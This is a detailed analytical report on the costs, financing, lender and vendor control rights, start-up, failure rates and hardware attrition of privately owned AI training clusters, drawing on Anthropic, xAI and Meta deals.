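| Building ready for chips | 4 to 9 months | 15 months for the first part, 2 to 4 years for all |
| New switchgear and transformers | None to 18 months | 2 to 4 years |
| Chips | 1 to 14 months | 6 to 18 months or more |

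Power takes the campus longer to get than anything else. On-site generation may cut the wait by several years, but for all except the luckiest buyers, the generators still take longer to arrive than the chips.

The longest wait for the reference cluster depends on the building and the buyer. If the building already has suitable switchgear, a favored Nvidia customer would wait longest for the building's conversion, while an unknown customer might wait longest for chips. If the building needs new switchgear, that could take longer than either. A developer that can't find a building with 25 to 48 megawatts would, like the builder of a campus, need a new power connection or a new set of generators, which could easily take two years.

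## Paying for a cluster, and what lenders and guarantors control

With new Blackwell chips, the reference cluster would cost roughly $700 million to $1 billion, and a 1-gigawatt campus about $39 billion. A rich company could buy the cluster outright, but most developers would have to borrow for the campus or lease it, which gives lenders, chip owners and guarantors rights over the hardware.

### What a cluster costs

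Most of the money goes on chips and the servers that hold them. At Nvidia's figure of $25 billion per gigawatt for Blackwell systems, the systems for the 25-megawatt reference cluster would cost about $625 million, or $48,000 per chip. In the table, this price is assumed to include network equipment, which accounted for about a sixth of Nvidia's data center revenue in the year to January 2026.

The best evidence on buildings comes from Epoch AI's August 2026 study of Anthropic's financing. The study's five data center projects borrowed between $7.7 million and $13.3 million per megawatt of computing equipment, or $10.6 million on average. Sponsors normally add their own money, so the table uses $12 million. Converting an existing building can be much cheaper. The low figure for the reference cluster uses the $2.7 million per megawatt that SpaceX once gave for Colossus 2. Generators cost $2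 million per megawatt, the price Anthropic reportedly agreed to pay in September.

| Item | Reference cluster, 25 MW | Campus, 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | $520 million | $21 billion |
| Networking | $105 million | $4 billion |
| Building, cooling and power distribution | $70 million to $300 million | $12 billion |
| On-site generators, if needed | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Total | $0.7 billion to $1 billion | $39 billion |

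These totals leave out land, storage and server makers' margins. If server prices rise by 15%, as some customers have been told to expect, the reference cluster would cost about $95 million more and the campus nearly $4 billion more. Filling the campus with Vera Rubin systems would bring its cost to about $54 billion but also give it more computing power.

Running costs are small by comparison. At an assumed electricity price of $80 per megawatt-hour, power would cost about $18 million a year for the reference cluster and about $700 million for the campus. Parts and support might cost 4% of the hardware price each year, or $25 million for the cluster and $1 billion for the campus. With staff, insurance and upkeep, the yearly totals come to roughly $60 million and $2 billion. Interest could easily double the cluster's yearly total if its owner borrowed the whole purchase price.

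Buying a cluster is an expensive way to do a single training run. At $1.34 per H100e-hour, the bulk price that Epoch AI assumes for Meta, renting 32,000 H100e for 90 days costs about $93 million. An owner would pay at least seven times as much up front, but could use the hardware for several more years.

### Who could pay

Only the hyperscalers could comfortably pay for a campus out of their own income. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and their peers expect to spend about $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to 董's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*. A $39 billion campus would cost less than 6% of that. Even these companies have issued nearly $160 billion of bonds this year.

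OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI would need outside money for a campus but not for the reference cluster. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and at that rate the cluster would cost as much as it spends in two or three weeks. Many large companies outside AI, most national governments and the richest individuals could also find $1 billion.

A typical start-up or university could neither pay for the reference cluster nor borrow the money, because it lacks the income to repay a loan of that size. A cluster for a run of 10^25 operations needs about a tenth of the hardware, so it would cost $70 million to $100 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

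### The $34.5 billion chip deal

Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan. Other companies borrowed the money, and investors lent it because Anthropic had promised to pay rent.

The larger part financed more than 1 gigawatt of Google's TPUs. AI XPV Platform, a special purpose vehicle (SPV), or company created for one transaction, borrows the money to buy the racks. It owns them and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the debt.

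Apollo's funds led the lenders, alongside Blackstone and several banks. They committed $34.5 billion in three tranches, or groups of debt with different claims on the SPV's money:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
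| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

A backstop is a stronger company's promise to cover part of the lenders' losses if the developer stops paying. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom may take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Sale proceeds go to the lenders, and Broadcom then covers what the A1 and A2 lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. The B lenders get only what is left. Apollo, which sponsors the SPV, takes the first loss and buys senior notes, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*.

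The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. Epoch AI treats this difference as the most that Broadcom's promise could be worth, because the A2 lenders also benefit from being repaid earlier.

The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the debt stays roughly in line with the equipment they could sell after a default. Epoch expects the SPV to have received about $24 billion by summer 2027.

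Broadcom has since helped arrange a larger deal of the same kind. On October 26, Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) described a new SPV that will buy Broadcom accelerators and network equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. Three banks are arranging the debt that has first claim on the equipment, and Blackstone has committed money that has a second claim. Broadcom supports the equipment's resale value up to the amount of the first-claim debt.

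Broadcom also lends to Anthropic directly. Under an agreement effective from March 2026, it will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of quarterly rent on chips. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic adds the 9% annual interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash. *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its stock market filing that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest. Broadcom is Anthropic's supplier, lessor, lender and guarantor, so a dispute in one role could affect the others.

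### The data center deals

Five projects borrowed the remaining $15.2 billion before construction began, to pay for buildings with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. At each site, a project company borrows the money, builds the data center and owns it. Fluidstack leases the finished space and subleases it to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

Epoch AI gives the most detail on Lake Mariner, a TeraWulf site financed with $3.2 billion of debt at 7.75%. TeraWulf has promised to fund the completion of the buildings. Fluidstack starts paying rent on each building when it is ready, under a ten-year lease that it can extend twice, by five years each time. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missing rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes toward the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

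Anthropic could therefore pay its rent on time and still get a different landlord if Fluidstack failed. If Google took over the lease, Anthropic would depend on a competitor for the building, which is the kind of dependence Anthropic Direct is meant to reduce.

### xAI's chip vehicle and Meta's Hyperion

xAI has also leased chips from an SPV. In January 2026, a fund run by Valor Equity Partners, a longtime investor in Musk's companies, agreed to buy $5.4 billion of computing equipment, including Nvidia Blackwell chips, and lease it to an xAI subsidiary. Apollo's funds led $3.5 billion of the financing, and Nvidia invested in the Valor fund. At $48,000 per chip, $5.4 billion would buy about 110,000 chips, as many as the first group at Colossus 2. A large part of what looks like xAI's own fleet may therefore be a dedicated lease. But the lease makes xAI responsible for upkeep, insurance and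 taxes, so xAI runs the machines, while Anthropic relies on contractors such as Fluidstack.

Meta used outside money for the buildings at Hyperion. In October 2025 it formed a joint venture owned 80% by funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl and 20% by Meta. The venture is spending about $27 billion on buildings and long-lasting power, cooling and network equipment. Most of this money came from bond investors. The deal does not cover the chips, which Meta can buy itself.

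Meta leases the whole site for an initial four years, with options to extend. It acts as its own guarantor, because it may owe the venture a capped payment for a fall in the site's value if it leaves during the first 16 years of operation. Blue Owl is the majority owner but has little part in daily operations, because Meta manages both construction and the finished property.

| | Anthropic's TPUs | Lake Mariner | xAI's leased chips | Hyperion |
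|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | AI XPV Platform | TeraWulf's project companies | Valor's fund | Blue Owl's funds (80%) and Meta (20%) |
| Paid first | A1 and A2 lenders | Project lenders | Lenders to the fund | Bondholders |
| Guarantor | Broadcom | Google | None announced | Meta |
| May take over the lease after a default | Broadcom | Google | Not public | Not public |

### Could a developer borrow without a backer?

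Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing, provided suppliers agree to carry part of the risk. The evidence is strong in Anthropic's case, because lenders made much of this commitment before the company's revenue rose from about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026.

Without such a supplier, a developer would have to rely on lenders like those in the B tranche. They lent $4.5 billion at 8.5%, only 13% of the chip debt, for a project that Broadcom had strong reasons to keep going. That doesn't show that anyone would have lent all $34.5 billion on those terms. A developer that Broadcom, Google and Nvidia all refused to back probably couldn't borrow enough for a campus. It would also have trouble getting the chips, since the companies that give these guarantees also supply the hardware.

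A backer matters much less for the reference cluster. The B tranche alone is more than four times the cluster's highest estimated cost, so a company with Anthropic's revenue could probably borrow enough without a guarantor. A company with little revenue would need backing from a rich owner or a government.

### Did the fall in AI shares change lending?

Lenders had become more cautious before AI shares fell sharply in November. 董 reports that all four high-yield data center bond sales since July were at a discount, compared with three of the previous ten. High-yield bonds are issued by borrowers with weak credit ratings. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner building a data center for Meta, had to offer 7.875% interest on $2.3 billion of bonds and sell them at 98.5 cents on the dollar, even though Meta, its tenant, has an excellent credit rating. Société Générale and two large Japanese banks had also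 become choosier about data center loans. No major deal had been withdrawn by then.

In mid-October, the yield on some of CoreWeave's bonds passed 15%, according to 杨 in *信贷恐慌击穿AI交易*. A bond's yield is the return investors demand to hold it, and it rises as the bond's price falls. CoreWeave had borrowed at least $35 billion. At 15%, a $1 billion loan for the reference cluster would cost $150 million a year in interest, compared with about $58 million at the A2 rate.

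The stronger companies that guarantee other borrowers' debts also came under pressure. 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026) reports that by late October, insuring against a default by Broadcom, SpaceX or Oracle cost about as much as it normally does for borrowers with weak ratings. This weakens Epoch AI's case more than CoreWeave's troubles do, because a guarantee reassures lenders only as far as they trust the guarantor. Yet large technology companies raised tens of billions of dollars that week, and Broadcom and its partners announced the $63 billion deal.

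The November sell-off made financing harder to get. Some banks that had been competing for AI deals a few weeks earlier were reluctant to finance more, even with guarantees from the best-known technology companies, according to Coglianese's *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026). By mid-November banks were cutting back data center loans and asking for higher interest rates, according to The Korea Daily's *AI investment risk* (2026).

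Epoch's conclusion was reasonable in August but is weaker now. Developers such as Anthropic have already secured large sums, and hyperscalers can spend their own income, so tighter financing mainly affects neoclouds and new developers. If it lasts, ownership of large clusters will become more concentrated. A buyer with $1 billion in cash would be largely unaffected, except that struggling neoclouds may have chips to sell.

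### Can lenders stop a developer that keeps paying?

Most of the known rights in Anthropic's deals depend on a default. Broadcom may take over the TPU lease only after Anthropic defaults, and Google's rights at Lake Mariner begin if Fluidstack defaults. The Broadcom notes also include a milder penalty that raises the interest rate but doesn't switch anything off. Rijo reports that notes issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period" carry 13% interest instead of 9%.

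Loan and lease agreements commonly treat insolvency, lapsed insurance, false statements to the lender and violations of law as defaults, along with missed payments. If a government banned a training run and the developer carried on, a lender might be able to declare a default even if every payment had been made. The lender's power would then depend on the government's decision, so it could reinforce a legal order but not replace one.

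A right to object to how the hardware is used, like AWS's right to suspend a customer it considers a security risk, would be much closer to a cloud cutoff. It is unclear whether Broadcom's chip lease contains a similar right. Anthropic filed the lease with its prospectus but blacked out large parts of its commercial agreements. Even with such a right, a lessor that doesn't operate the machines would have trouble finding out what they were computing.

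Lenders also have a financial reason to leave a paying developer alone. They depend on the rent, and used racks may not sell for enough to cover the debt, so they are unlikely to shut down a working data center voluntarily. A dispute over an Oracle project in New Mexico shows how lenders protect that income. After delays in the power supply, Oracle notified the project's developer that events beyond its control might excuse it from its obligations. People familiar with the $18 billion loan told The Information that Oracle would still owe rent even if the site never got power, according to 董.

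If a lender did act, it would normally have to give the developer notice and time to fix the breach. It might then need a court's help to remove the racks. In the United States, a bankruptcy filing by the developer would automatically halt repossession, at least for a time. A training run near completion could finish in the meantime.

Rental contracts can protect the customer much less. SpaceX rents capacity at two data center clusters to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, and either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors. SpaceX can therefore end the contract even if Anthropic hasn't defaulted, though 90 days is just long enough to complete the reference training run.

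Default is a real possibility for a developer with fixed commitments as large as Anthropic's. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company must pay much of what it has promised cloud providers whether or not it uses the capacity, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of another company's power purchases. If Anthropic's revenue fell far enough for it to miss payments, Broadcom could gain control of racks that it has no known right to interfere with today.

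Lenders have more influence over expansion than over machines already in use. They can refuse the next loan for any reason, and agreements that release money in stages usually let them withhold later payments after a default. A developer that has paid cash for a reference cluster and doesn't plan to expand has no lender or guarantor to satisfy.

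## Starting up and running a new cluster

Bring-up is the work of turning installed hardware into a cluster that can reliably run a large training job. Cloud customers can leave most of it to the provider, which rents out machines that already work together. An owner has to do it or pay someone else to, and mistakes can waste more than half of the cluster's computing power.

### From one server to the whole cluster

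The chips in a large training job work in step, so a failed chip stops the job and a slow one delays all the others. Engineers therefore test individual servers, which usually have eight GPUs each, before connecting them in stages.

| Step | Work | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test servers | Install matching firmware and run every chip at full load | Memory errors, chips that drop out |
| 2. Remove faulty parts | Replace or set aside bad servers, then retest | A repaired server fails again in a real job |
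| 3. Check cables and routes | Measure the speed of every link | Loose, dirty or swapped cables |
| 4. Tune communication | Adjust how the chips exchange data | One chip doesn't respond and the job hangs |
| 5. Set up storage | Load data and save checkpoints | Storage slows when every server uses it at once |
| 6. Scale up the job | Go from hundreds of chips to all of them | Speed per chip falls, power demand swings |

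Most faults are inside the servers. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by Lablup, a Korean maker of cluster management software, reproduces a breakdown of faults in ByteDance clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs. Server hardware caused 56% of the faults, including 39% from memory errors, and software caused 28%. Lablup also studied a cluster of 63 servers with 504 Nvidia B200 chips. Three servers accounted for more than half of the times operators took a server out of use. Some of these removals were precautions, but finding a few bad machines early saves a lot of trouble.

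Some defective chips pass every test and then return wrong numbers without reporting an error. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), heavy training loads can trigger defects that factory tests miss, and Google has estimated that such an error occurs every week or two when it trains its Gemini models. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes 37 interruptions at Meta from wrong or invalid numbers. Engineers traced them to seven servers in investigations that took several hours to several days.

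A bad connector may slow a network link without breaking it, so engineers have to measure each link's speed, not just check that it works. Distance also adds delay, so they keep the chips that exchange data most often close together. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Meta's largest cluster, the delay between chips in different buildings is 30 times as long as within one rack.

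The chips exchange data through a communication library, usually Nvidia's NCCL. If one chip fails to join an exchange, the whole job can stop without an obvious alert, which *Mycroft* (2025) calls a gray failure. Meta built a tool that identified the server responsible in 97.8% of about 1,500 failures that engineers caused on purpose. Meta also found NCCL limiting at the scale of its Llama 4 models and wrote its own version, which shortened training steps by up to 12% and made jobs on 96,000 GPUs start as much as 11 times faster.

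Storage problems can go unnoticed until a job is large. In the cluster Lablup studied, a bottleneck that had not shown up in tests with two to four servers appeared with 60. At one point, servers competing for the same data files delayed the start of training by more than eight hours. When training restarted, checkpoints loaded at only about a fifth of the storage system's maximum speed, so faster storage alone would probably not have helped.

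Speed per chip also tends to fall as a job grows. When engineers expanded a job from 16 to 60 servers on the same cluster, throughput dropped from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second, presumably per chip. They had to change how they divided the model among the chips to recover the lost speed.

Few developers publish how long this takes. Nvidia reported 19 days from the first rack to the start of training at Colossus 1, and hyperscalers needed about a month for their first Vera Rubin systems. The reference cluster would probably take an experienced team one month and a new team up to three. A 1-gigawatt campus might need two to six months after the last chips arrive, though its earlier buildings would already be running.

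### How often a large job fails

Failures continue after bring-up. The best-known record is from Meta's training of Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s, which the company described in 2024. The job had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Software handled nearly all of them, and Meta reported that only three required significant manual intervention. ByteDance's *MegaScale* paper, also from 2024, describes a run of several weeks on more than 10,000 GPUs that restarted over 100 times, mostly without human help.

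The next table compares failure rates, assuming eight GPUs per server.

| Cluster | Reported failures | Per 1,000 servers per day |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 419 in 54 days | 3.8 |
| Meta, later job, about 32,000 GPUs | Given as a rate | 2.3 |
| Lablup's study, 504 GPUs | 17 in 55 days | 4.9 |
| Meta, about 100,000 GPUs | One every 18 minutes | 6.4 |

A reference cluster with 32,000 H100s would stop about nine times a day if it failed at the same rate as Meta's later job. Meta still spent 95% to 97% of the time on useful training, so a 90-day run would lose only three to five days. A version with 13,000 Blackwell chips might fail four to eight times a day, although the higher figure relies on Lablup's small sample.

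Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a training job on 100,000 GPUs took up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, only 44% of the time would be left for training. They divided the cluster into groups that can fail and restart while the others continue. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after each failure to three minutes, which would raise the share of time spent training to 80%.

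The 44% may be too pessimistic. If failures grew in proportion to the number of chips, Meta's rate at 32,000 GPUs would mean one failure every 50 minutes at 100,000, and ordinary restarts would leave about 80% of the time for training. Lablup also cites an estimate of one failure every 30 minutes. But a single job across a campus of 360,000 Blackwell chips would fail about every 14 minutes even at Meta's lower rate. The owner would need software like Meta's or would have to run several smaller jobs.

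### Power swings

Any large training job causes power swings like those xAI smoothed with batteries in Memphis. When an H100 stops to exchange data, its power draw drops by about 80% almost instantly, according to *EasyRider* (2026). *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates a swing of 66.7 megawatts for 100,000 H100s. Scaled to the reference cluster, that would be about 21 megawatts, nearly half its total demand. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) explains that power can also change suddenly when a job starts, saves a checkpoint or recovers from a fault.

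Utilities have begun to see the effects. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a pattern on Dominion's grid that repeated every 2.5 seconds, which observers first mistook for a stability problem. A faster oscillation came from an area with many data centers and lasted about two hours. The owner of one facility confirmed that its backup power equipment had caused it.

An owner can also smooth the power load with software. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for 83,000 GB200 chips, a Blackwell model. During pauses, the chips run meaningless calculations that draw up to 800 watts each. This removed the power swings caused by training and slowed the real work by less than 3%, though it uses extra electricity.

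A site that runs on its own generators has no large grid to absorb the swings. *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35* (Owen, 2026) gives a secondhand account, based on a CNBC film, in which the load at Colossus 1 damaged the gas turbines, so xAI had to go back to the grid. xAI has since powered Colossus 2 almost entirely from turbines, so it has apparently found a way to manage the swings.

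### What low utilization costs

Even a cluster that rarely fails can be slow. The number of chips a run needs depends on model FLOP utilization (MFU), the useful share of their theoretical speed. For 10^26 operations on H100s,

number of chips = 10^26 / (10^15 × MFU × training time in seconds).

At 40% MFU, the owner needs about 32,000 chips to finish in 90 days. If MFU falls to 20%, the owner needs 64,000 chips, or 180 days with the original 32,000. Doubling the hardware in the Blackwell version of the cluster would cost about another $625 million.

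Meta reported an MFU of 38% to 43% for Llama 3, and ByteDance reached 55% on 12,288 GPUs. A researcher at a rival of xAI thinks it is hard for most developers to exceed 40%, according to The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*. A newcomer should therefore plan for less than the 40% assumed for the reference cluster, at least in its first run.

### Did Colossus 1's mix of chips make it unfit for training?

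xAI's own utilization was far lower. The Information reports that an internal memo put its MFU at about 11% across roughly 500,000 GPUs. At that rate, a 90-day run of 10^26 operations would take about 117,000 H100s. In May 2026 SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic, and several reports connected the two facts.

The Tom's Hardware article *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports an analysis by Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank. By the bank's count, Colossus 1 had about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s, because xAI had installed whatever it could get. The article attributes the 11% to this mix, since the faster GB200s had to wait for the H100s.

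The numbers don't support that explanation. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so only the GB200s differed much. At about 2.5 H100e each, they raised the site's capacity to 250,000 H100e. If every GB200 had run only as fast as an H100, the site would still have delivered 220,000 H100e, a loss of 12%. That would reduce an MFU of 40% to about 35%. Engineers could also have left the GB200s out of the job. The 11% also covers all of xAI's chips, not just those at Colossus 1.

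Ludlow (2026), in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*, gives a more convincing account, citing people familiar with the matter. SpaceX had wanted to train its largest models across three campuses, but Colossus 1 was more than 10 miles from the other two, and its aging network added to the delays between them. Its older chips would also have held back the newer ones at the other two. SpaceX did not respond to Ludlow's request for comment. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, concludes from this report that SpaceX "could not make the facility work" for its own models. This overstates the report's findings, because the specific problems Ludlow describes came from linking the sites.

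Musk gave a simpler explanation in a post that Willison (2026) quotes in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, writing that the company had already moved training to Colossus 2. This is compatible with Ludlow's account, since a company that can't combine two sites has good reason to train at the newer one. Musk also reserved the right to take back the computing if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity", which would let SpaceX impose a cloud cutoff.

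Colossus 1 could train models on its own. xAI trained Grok 3 there, and SemiAnalysis described the site, including its GB200s, as the largest fully operational "single-coherent cluster", not counting Google's linked data centers.

Software may explain more of the low utilization. gentic.news' *xAI Drops JAX, Builds Custom C Training Framework After <10% MFU* reports that xAI replaced training software that had achieved less than 10% utilization. The article is a machine-written summary of a SemiAnalysis post, so it is weak evidence, but its figure is close to the one in the memo. xAI's uneven demand for computing probably contributed too, because chips stand idle while researchers study one experiment's results and plan the next. Musk evidently still saw waste as a problem in November, when, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports, he warned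 engineers that they could lose their jobs over it.

### The staff a cluster needs

Developers rarely publish how many people run their clusters. The table gives rough estimates for the reference cluster once it is working. Keeping one position filled around the clock takes about five employees, so having two or three repair technicians always on duty takes 10 to 15.

| Work | People | Where they work now |
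|---|---|---|
| Server and cable repair | 10–15 | Data center operators, server makers |
| Power and cooling | 5–10 | Data centers, power plants, factories |
| Network | 4–6 | Hyperscalers, neoclouds, network vendors |
| Storage | 2–4 | Storage vendors, supercomputing centers |
| Cluster software | 4–6 | Neoclouds, supercomputing centers |
| Training speed and communication | 5–9 | AI developers, chipmakers |
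| Total | 30–50 | |

Only 15 to 25 of these people are specialists in large computing clusters. The rest have skills that many contractors can supply. Starting up the cluster might take twice as many people for a few months. A campus would need several hundred technicians but perhaps only 60 to 100 specialists, because much of the software work is the same for any number of chips.

Vendors can fill many of the specialist jobs, at least during bring-up. In the project Lablup studied, five organizations shared the monitoring data: the telecom company SKT, the start-up Upstage, Lablup, Nvidia's Korean branch and the storage company VAST Data. Lablup argues that none of them could have found the storage bottleneck alone. Lablup sells cluster software, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but xAI also relied on vendors' engineers in Memphis. The Korean cluster had about 4% of the reference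 cluster's capacity, so a larger project would probably need more experts of its own.

Free software replaces some expertise as well. Meta has published the code of its communication library and papers on how it finds faults. ByteDance describes similar methods in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), including standby machines that take over from failed ones. A newcomer still needs people who can adapt these tools to its hardware.

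Automation already handles much of the overnight work of running a cluster. In Lablup's data, automatic restarts eventually got training going again in a third of cases, compared with an eighth for manual restarts, and cut typical downtime from 3.3 hours to 1.9. The data included only 12 automatic cases, and repeated restarts did not help when the underlying fault remained.

AI agents can restart jobs, read logs, find the likely cause of a fault, and write and test faster code. xAI reportedly wrote its new training software with Grok Build, its own coding agent. With good agents and vendor support, a newcomer might run a cluster with 5 to 10 specialists of its own, though it would still need technicians to replace parts and cables. If it rents its agents from another developer, a cutoff could also leave it without any, unless it can run a capable model on its own chips.

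### How long from decision to training?

The chip, power, building and hiring tracks run in parallel, so the total time is the longest track plus bring-up. The table combines the earlier estimates of chip, power and building times with the bring-up times above. It excludes the time the developer needs to raise money and choose a site, which could add several months.

| Case | Longest track | Bring-up | Total |
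|---|---|---|---|
| Reference cluster, favored buyer, suitable building | Building: 4–9 months | 1–3 months | 5–12 months |
| Reference cluster, unknown buyer, suitable building | Building or chips: 4–14 months | 1–3 months | 5–17 months |
| Reference cluster, new generators | Power: 18–30 months | 1–3 months | 19–33 months |
| 1-gigawatt campus, on-site generation | Power or building: 2–4 years | 2–6 months | 2–4.5 years |
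| 1-gigawatt campus, grid power | Grid connection: 3–7 years or more | 2–6 months | 3–7.5 years or more |

A suitable building already has enough power and the right switchgear. If the switchgear is missing, the reference cluster could take up to 21 months. The shortest total is five months, which is close to what xAI achieved at Colossus 1 with unusual help.

The first building of a campus could start training after about 16 to 18 months if power is available by then. One 50-megawatt building full of Blackwell chips would hold two reference clusters.

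## What an owner still needs from its vendors

A working cluster still needs parts, software updates and expert help, mostly from the companies that supplied it. If they all withdrew, the cluster would shrink over months or years rather than stop at once, because today's AI chips keep running without their maker's permission. If a chip needed a regularly renewed license to run, the license issuer would have much the same power as a cloud provider. No major AI chip appears to work this way yet.

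### What happens when support ends

The table shows the effect on hardware that is already running. The times are rough estimates that assume the owner has a normal stock of spare parts.

| Need | Effect if the vendor withdraws | When the owner would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement chips and boards | Degrades, as failed chips stay out of use | Months to years |
| Network cards, cables and switches | Degrades, unless another maker's parts fit | Months |
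| Cooling parts | Affected racks stop when a part fails and no spare is left | Months |
| Firmware and drivers | Stops improving, but installed versions keep working | When new software needs a newer driver |
| Security fixes | Keeps running, with a growing risk of break-ins | Unpredictable |
| Licensed management software | Chips keep running, but the software may stop | When the subscription expires |
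| Field engineers | Degrades, as hard faults take longer to fix | At the next hard fault |

A cooling failure can stop a rack fastest, because chips overheat and shut down within minutes. But pumps, seals and valves are ordinary industrial parts that many companies make. Network parts are easy to stockpile. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and switches fail each month. With one link per chip, the reference cluster would lose about 18 links a month, so a few hundred spares would last more than a year.

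A vendor's legal rights go further than its practical control. Data center hardware typically carries a warranty of about three years, which promises repair or replacement. A vendor that breaks this promise may owe the customer money, but the hardware keeps working. The 2025 version of Nvidia's license for CUDA, the software that most programs for its GPUs depend on, let Nvidia end the license if it stopped offering the software in a country. The user then had to delete every copy, but Nvidia would have had to enforce that in court, since ending the license doesn't disable installed software.

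Some management software checks for a valid license and may stop when a subscription runs out. The owner can usually replace it with free software such as Slurm, which many supercomputing centers use to schedule jobs.

Even the largest owners rely on vendors' engineers. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), Meta's researchers thank Nvidia's teams in Israel for helping them diagnose failures and slow network connections. A new owner would miss this help most during bring-up, when many faults are unfamiliar. After a year of operation, its own staff would have seen most of them.

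### Nvidia systems and TPUs

An owner of Nvidia systems can turn to companies other than Nvidia. Several manufacturers build the servers, independent firms repair them, and a second-hand market supplies parts. Thousands of engineers outside Nvidia also know how to run the systems.

An owner of TPUs has almost none of this. Until recently nearly all TPUs were in Google's data centers, so few outsiders have repaired one. Google has published much of the compiler, which translates a developer's code for the chip, but not the library that runs the result. It also designed the optical switches that connect groups of chips in its largest TPU systems. If Google and Broadcom both withdrew, the owner would have to take spare parts from its own racks and fix software faults without the full source code.

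Anthropic is the main developer in this position, although it leases its TPUs. Broadcom's backstop gives it a strong reason to keep them working, while Google has less at stake in those racks. It is unclear what support either company has promised Anthropic.

### How fast a cluster would shrink

Suppose an owner can't replace any chips and permanently loses a fraction r of them each year. A cluster that starts with N chips then has

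N(1 − r)^t

chips left after t years. The difficulty is choosing r, because most published records count interruptions to jobs, and a chip that interrupts a job often still works.

*Leto* (2026) separates failures after which training can resume on the same hardware from those that require a reset, repair or replacement. It cites ByteDance data in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting fixed 73%. Many of the remaining failures don't destroy a chip either. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes an error on Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 GPUs, that took a server out of use for 23 hours even though it needed only a reboot.

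The lowest GPU loss rate, 0.8% a year, comes from *DumpsterCluster* (2026), which followed 128 second-hand Nvidia V100s, a 2017 model, for a year. Only eight of the 58 incidents required a new part, and only one of those parts was a GPU, so the rate is based on a very small sample.

Meta's training job on about 32,000 GPUs gives a better estimate. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 214 of its interruptions, just under a third, to faults in the GPUs' memory, processors and cooling contacts. The job was interrupted about nine times a day, so a full year would bring about 1,060 such faults. Even if each one destroyed a different chip, Meta would lose only 3.3% of its chips a year.

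Data from Titan, a retired American supercomputer, point to a similar rate over a longer period. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyzes 19,319 Titan GPUs, of which 4,220 had a serious memory error or lost contact with their server over nearly seven years. This is about 3.5% a year if every GPU ran for the whole period. The rate was higher if some ran for less time, but not every failure was permanent. Together with Meta's figure, this makes 4% a reasonable middle estimate.

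The highest figure comes from IBM, which reported hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month and said many of the failures needed repair by the vendor, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). If none of the failed hardware returned to use, the annual loss would be 22% to 46%. This assumption is very pessimistic, because an owner's technicians can replace many failed parts themselves. The table applies these rates to the reference cluster's 32,000 H100s.

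| Annual loss | Chips after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time to lose a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31,700 | 31,000 | 30,400 | 22 years |
| 4% | 30,700 | 28,300 | 26,100 | 5.5 years |
| 22% | 25,000 | 15,200 | 9,200 | 11 months |
| 46% | 17,300 | 5,000 | 1,500 | 4 months |

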